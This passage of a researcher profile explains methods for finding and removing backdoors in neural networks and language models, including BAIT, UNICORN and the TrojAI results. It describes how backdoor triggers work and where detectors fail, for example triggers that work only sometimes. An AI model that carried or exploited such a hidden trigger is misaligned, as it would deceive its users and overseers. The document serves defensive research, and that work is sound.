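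Whether a backdoor was planted or arose naturally matters to someone investigating an attack, but less to someone deciding whether to use the model, because an attacker who discovers a natural backdoor can exploit it much like a planted one. Reese and colleagues therefore also see a use for backdoor scanners in finding ordinary safety flaws.

Removing a backdoor is a separate problem from finding it. In one set of tests, the Purdue-UMass team used triggers recovered by DBS to repair language models, cutting the attack's success rate from 98.7% to 5.8%. An attacker who can try repeatedly may still need only one success. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem because existing methods can weaken a backdoor but can't guarantee that nothing remains. Repairs can also make a model worse at its normal tasks, with no benefit if it never had a backdoor.

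### Large language models and BAIT

Large language models are even harder to scan. A trigger could be almost any phrase, or something less definite, such as a topic or the course of a conversation. Reese and colleagues conclude that the number of possible inputs and the subtlety of new attacks make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible".

The strongest evidence that detection is still worth pursuing comes from the Purdue-UMass team's own BAIT (2025), which searches for the text the attacker wants the model to produce instead of the trigger. A model trained to produce a fixed sentence in response to a trigger also learns which word follows which in that sentence. Given the first word, it tends to continue with the rest, even without the trigger.

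Language models work with tokens, which are words or parts of words. If the attacker's text consists of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, BAIT looks for a sequence in which this quantity stays high at every step:

E*ₓ*[P(yᵢ₊₁ | x, y₁ … yᵢ)]

BAIT estimates the probability that the model produces a given next token after an ordinary prompt *x* and the tokens so far, averaged over many prompts. It tries each token in the vocabulary as a starting point and follows the most likely continuations. Most starting points lead to text that varies with the prompt. If one leads to the same text with high probability whatever the prompt, BAIT reports a backdoor. The team proved, under certain assumptions, that the attacker's text should stand out in this way. The averages are less reliable when the number of prompts is limited, so BAIT keeps several candidates at each step.

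The team tested BAIT on 125 language models, about half of them with backdoors. Three of the models were closed and available only through OpenAI's online service. BAIT's average AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five methods that search for the trigger and the target text together. BAIT also scored a perfect 1.00 in both versions of TrojAI's first language-model round, with no adjustment for the second.

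The perfect score is limited evidence because the test set for that round contained only 12 models, and four teams achieved the same result. The larger experiment is better evidence, but the team planted most of those backdoors itself, and each had a fixed target of no more than 20 words. BAIT would have no fixed text to find if a backdoor made a model write insecure code that was worded differently each time. The open models in the experiment had seven or eight billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Reese and colleagues list larger models, reasoning models and AI agents among the areas that TrojAI did not cover.

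One follow-up test suggests that even simple backdoors can escape detection if they are unreliable. TrojAI's language-model round included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. The test team later ran the four detectors with perfect scores on 12 models whose triggers worked less often. Performance varied widely, and at worst was roughly as good as guessing. Reese and colleagues do not name the four detectors, so BAIT's result is unclear. An unreliable trigger may still be enough for an attacker who can try it many times.

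## Students, collaborators and research at Rutgers and UMass Amherst

Ma is usually listed last, the supervisor's place, on papers from the group he built at Rutgers and UMass Amherst, whereas he is often second to last on papers from Zhang's group. Two of his doctoral students at Rutgers continued different parts of his earlier research. Hailun Ding worked on tracing attacks through logs, and Zhenting Wang worked on backdoors and later on AI-generated images.

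Ding joined IBM Research as a research scientist in February 2025 and received a doctorate that May. According to Wang's website, Wang also earned a doctorate at Rutgers, with Ma and Dimitris Metaxas as advisers, and is now a research scientist senior manager at Accenture's Center for Advanced AI.

### AirTag: finding an attack in the text of a log

ProTracer and MPI produced more precise records, but an investigator still had to trace the attack through them. ATLAS (2021), on which Ma was third of eight authors, automated part of that work. It turns a log into a causal graph, starts from a known clue such as a malicious website, and uses a trained model to identify which other nodes belong to the attack.

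ATLAS needs experts to label its training data as malicious or harmless, and building and handling the graph takes up about 96% of its running time. In *AIRTAG* (2023), Ding, Zhai and colleagues set out to remove both drawbacks. AirTag works on the log text and draws a graph only at the end, for the investigator to read. Ding was the first of four authors and Ma the last.

In the team's main example, an employee called Alice clicks a phishing link, downloads a document and opens it in Word. The document exploits a flaw in Word to run malware, which collects PDF files and sends them to the attacker. Firefox and Word carry on with ordinary work throughout, so the log mixes harmless and malicious events. AirTag separates them as follows:

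1. It merges the logs of the operating system, the browser and the service that looks up web addresses, in order of time.
2. It splits each entry into small pieces. Ordinary language software would treat a path such as C:\home\alice as one unknown word, but AirTag splits it at the slashes, so that files in the same folder have pieces in common.
3. It retrains BERT, a language model that converts text into lists of numbers, on unlabelled logs. BERT practises by predicting a hidden word from the words around it, and by predicting whether one event follows another.
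4. It fits a boundary around the numbers that represent normal activity and flags entries that fall outside. This takes no examples of attacks, provided that most of the training log is harmless.
5. It drops a flagged entry if the words in each of its fields are common ones for that field, with some allowance for rare names such as those of temporary files.
6. It joins the remaining entries into a causal graph, searching the original log for events that connect separate fragments.

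The fourth step uses a one-class support vector machine, a type of classifier that Ma had also used in NIC.

Ding and colleagues tested AirTag on 19 attack scenarios. Ten came from the ATLAS project. The team staged another six, in which the attack failed or stopped partway, and took three from other researchers. The table gives average results for the ATLAS and staged scenarios, counted by log entry.

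| Attacks | Attack entries found by AirTag | Found by ATLAS | Harmless entries flagged by AirTag | Flagged by ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS project | 99.8% | 90.8% | 6.2% | 22.7% |
| Failed or partial | 99.2% | 91.7% | 14.8% | 28.8% |

The paper's results section supports the two differences between the systems given in the first row, but its abstract swaps them. AirTag was also about 2.5 times as fast, averaging under two minutes compared with just over four.

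The gap was widest on the three scenarios from other researchers, where AirTag found 99.2% of the attack entries and ATLAS found 56.9%. Ding and colleagues attribute the gap to ATLAS learning what past attacks looked like, which lets an attacker who works differently escape it. But ATLAS was designed for Windows logs, and the team had to adapt it because these logs were mainly from Linux, which may explain some of the gap.

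ATLAS's results also depend heavily on the clue it starts from. In four attacks on single machines, it found 94.5% of the attack entries and flagged 0.2% of the harmless ones when it started from the malicious website's name. When it started from the malware file, it found all the attack entries but flagged 76.4% of the harmless ones. AirTag flagged 6.3% of the harmless entries in the same attacks. An investigator with the right clue would therefore get far fewer false alarms from ATLAS, but AirTag's results don't depend on finding that clue.

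Much of AirTag's precision comes from the simple word-frequency filter in step 5. In those four attacks, the language model and classifier alone flagged about half of the harmless entries, and the filter lowered that share by 44 percentage points.

Even a 6.2% false alarm rate produces many false alarms in a large log. If 5% of a million entries belonged to an attack, a typical share for several of the test logs, AirTag at its average rates would flag 49,900 attack entries and 58,900 harmless ones. Real attacks usually account for a much smaller share of entries. In one of the test logs from other researchers, it was 0.001%. Ding and colleagues accept more false alarms because they consider a missed attack worse.

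Some evidence suggests that AirTag does more than memorise its training logs. Each of the four single-machine test logs contained between 499 and 2,114 websites that were absent from training, and renaming the malware files barely changed the results. However, the training logs for the main tests came from the same project as the test logs, so these tests were easier than applying AirTag to another company's computers. The team expects a model trained only on system logs to do relatively poorly on browser logs.

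An attack that runs only in memory may leave nothing in the log for AirTag to find. Attackers can also imitate normal activity. BERT tends to give most log entries similar numbers, which makes a disguised attack harder to separate from ordinary events.

### UNICORN: searching for more than one type of trigger

The trigger inversion methods for images described earlier mostly look for a fixed pattern covering a small part of the picture. But in the office door example, the attacker could have given the training photographs a warm tint instead of adding yellow-framed glasses. A tint changes every pixel by an amount that depends on its original colour, so no small patch can reproduce it.

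*UNICORN* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2023) handles such triggers by changing how it represents the image. A photo editor might describe the tint as one setting, "warmth", moved to a fixed value, so in terms of settings the trigger is again a small, fixed change. All four authors were at Rutgers, with Wang listed first and Ma last. The system is unrelated to Unicorn, a 2020 intrusion detector that uses provenance.

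In the notation of the earlier formula, the image with the trigger is now

x′ = φ⁻¹((1 − *m*)·φ(x) + *m*·*p*)

The function φ converts the ordinary image *x* into the other representation. The mask *m* and pattern *p* alter that representation, and φ⁻¹ converts the result back into pixels. If φ leaves the image unchanged, this is the formula Neural Cleanse uses. The defender doesn't know which φ the attacker's trigger requires, so UNICORN trains two neural networks to act as φ and φ⁻¹ while it searches for the mask and pattern.

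This freedom creates a new problem, because a flexible enough conversion could make a model change its answer even if it had no backdoor. UNICORN therefore restricts the search in four ways:

- Converting an image and converting it back must give nearly the same image.
- The mask may cover no more than about a tenth of the new representation.
- The image with the trigger must still look like the original.
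- The trigger must override everything else in the image. To check this, UNICORN takes the activity inside the model that it attributes to the trigger, combines it with the remaining activity from a different image, and tests whether the model still gives the attacker's answer.

The last restriction, which is similar to the idea behind ABS, raised the success rate of the recovered triggers from 65% to 94% in tests on one network design.

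Wang and colleagues tested UNICORN on nine network designs and eight types of backdoor, using ten ordinary images for each label. On average, the recovered triggers changed the model's answer to the attacker's label 95.6% of the time. This measures how well the search works on models known to have backdoors. The team also tested whether UNICORN can tell backdoored models from clean ones, which matters more to someone with an unfamiliar model. For this test they used small colour pictures, with 20 backdoored and 20 clean models for each type of trigger.

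| Method | Coloured patch | Instagram filter | Slight warping of the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 95.0% | 52.5% | 67.5% |
| K-Arm | 100% | 50.0% | 72.5% |
| UNICORN | 95.0% | 97.5% | 92.5% |

The figures are the share of models classified correctly, so 50% is no better than guessing. UNICORN has no advantage for patches and takes 2.7 times as long as Neural Cleanse. It is worth the extra time when the defender doesn't know what type of trigger to expect, which is usually the case.

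This comparison used only one network design, and the team chose the trigger types. In the TrojAI final report, Reese and colleagues describe UNICORN as a "robust solution", but their figures come from the original paper, not from tests on NIST's withheld models. UNICORN also works only on images. Wang and colleagues left text, where triggers can be just as varied, for later work.

### DIAGNOSIS: detecting the use of someone's pictures

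The warping in the last column of the table is too slight for most people to notice, but a model can learn to recognise it. *DIAGNOSIS* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which appeared at ICLR in 2024, used the same effect to make a tool for artists and other owners of pictures.

Suppose an illustrator suspects that a company has trained a text-to-image model, which generates pictures from written descriptions, on her work without permission. The model may imitate her style without reproducing any one picture, and tests for whether a particular picture was in the training data are unreliable. The best existing test that Wang and colleagues cite had a success rate of only 66.1% on one version of Stable Diffusion, a widely used model, even with access to its inner workings. With DIAGNOSIS, the illustrator would do the following:

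1. Before publishing her pictures, she warps them slightly, in a way that she keeps secret.
2. She trains a classifier to distinguish warped pictures from unwarped ones.
3. Later, she has the suspect model generate 50 pictures. She needs only to be able to use the model, not to see inside it.
4. She runs the classifier on those pictures. If it finds the warping in enough of them, she concludes that the model learned it from her work.

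A statistical test decides how many are enough. DIAGNOSIS reports unauthorised use if

√(N − 1)·(α − β − τ) > t·√(α − α²)

N is the number of generated pictures, and α is the share in which the classifier finds the warping. β is the rate at which it mistakenly finds warping in unmarked pictures, and τ is a safety margin of 0.05. The value of t, about 1.68 for 50 pictures, sets the test's significance level at 5%. If β is zero, the threshold for α is about 13%, or seven pictures out of 50.

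In the first of two versions, the owner marks only the pictures. In the second, she also adds a meaningless word, "tq", to the captions of the marked pictures. The model then learns to produce warped pictures when a request contains "tq", so the owner has in effect planted a harmless backdoor.

The team adapted existing models to four collections of pictures, including cartoon characters, celebrities' faces and birds. In each of nine settings, DIAGNOSIS correctly classified all 20 models trained on marked pictures and all 20 others. On average, the classifier found the warping in 91.2% of the pictures produced by models trained on marked pictures and 5.1% of those produced by the others. Models trained on marked pictures produced slightly less realistic images by a standard measure.

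The version without captions becomes much weaker when the owner marks only some of her pictures. In the test with cartoon characters, the warping appeared in 96% of generated pictures when she had marked all of hers, 38% when she had marked half and 12%, just below the threshold, when she had marked a tenth. The caption version reached 92% with only one in 50 of her pictures marked, but it would fail if the company wrote its own captions instead of using hers.

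Wang and colleagues also considered a company that knows about the marking but not the exact warp. Heavy blurring, added noise and extreme compression of the training pictures did not hide the use of marked pictures, and they made the model's output worse. The team did not test the case where the company had discovered the warp. DIAGNOSIS also does not work for pictures that were already online without a mark.

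Ma was the last of five authors, but the paper came less from his own group than UNICORN did. Wang did the work during an internship at Sony AI, and Lingjuan Lyu of Sony AI was the corresponding author. Wang, Ma and others also published papers in 2023 and 2024 on the reverse problem of finding out which model generated a given picture.

### Lasting collaborators

Ma has continued to publish with several researchers outside his group of students. The list gives one joint work for each.

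- **Xiangyu Zhang**, his doctoral adviser at Purdue: *Elijah* (2024), on removing backdoors from image-generating models. Ma was eighth of 11 authors and Zhang was last.
- **Juan Zhai**, a co-author of both AirTag and UNICORN, who also moved from Rutgers to UMass Amherst: *C2S* (2020), on translating programmers' comments into formal specifications that software tools can check. Zhai was first of nine authors and Ma was seventh.
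- **Chao Shen**: *AutoTrainer* (2021), a system that detects and repairs problems while a neural network is training. Ma was third of four authors and Shen was last.
- **Yang Zhang**: *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2022), on backdoors whose triggers vary from one input to the next. Ma was fourth of five authors and Zhang was last.
- **Amir Houmansadr**, a colleague at UMass Amherst: a survey of federated unlearning, which means removing the influence of some training data from a model that many participants trained together. A journal version appeared in June 2026.

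Ma's work with Zhai and Shen includes a good deal of software engineering, such as testing and repairing AI systems, that has little to do with deliberate attacks.

### The AI Security Lab and AI Safety Initiative

Houmansadr leads the UMass AI Security Lab with Eugene Bagdasarian, an assistant professor who studies attacks on deployed AI systems. Bagdasarian also leads the AI Safety Initiative with Shlomo Zilberstein. UMass Amherst lists Ma as an affiliate of both the lab and the initiative.

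The lab's spring 2025 seminar programme, published by UMass Amherst AI Security, included talks on checking whether models leak private data, attacking AI agents in use, and designing systems to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads. Speakers came from other universities and from companies including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft.

The UMass Amherst AI Safety Initiative works on alignment (making AI systems act according to human values and intentions), robustness, interpretability and governance. Most of Ma's research on AI fits best under robustness, which the initiative describes as reliable performance in unexpected situations.

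### Recent work and published positions

Ma's recent papers extend the same interests to large language models and the data behind them. CSAuthors, an online bibliography of computer scientists, lists *Train in Vain* (April 2026), on altering collections of code so that others cannot usefully train models on them without permission. This approach tries to prevent the unauthorised training that DIAGNOSIS detects afterwards. *Rethinking Provenance Completeness with a Learning-Based Linux Scheduler* (October 2025) returns to the problem of keeping a complete provenance record of events. It uses machine learning in the scheduler, the part of the operating system that decides which program runs next.

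Some of Ma's joint papers also take positions on how people should use and study AI. In *DIAGNOSIS*, Wang and colleagues treat training on an artist's work without permission or credit as a problem that needs a technical remedy, but they want the remedy to allow permitted training. They criticise Glaze, a tool that alters pictures so that models learn the wrong style, because it blocks permitted training as well. In *UNICORN*, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that research on attacking AI can raise ethical concerns, and defend theirs by saying it can make models more secure.

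Ma also co-authored *Safety at Scale: A Comprehensive Survey of Large Model Safety* (2025). The journal version, published the same year, added AI agents to the title. As with the other papers, co-authorship alone does not establish Ma's personal view on AI risk or governance.
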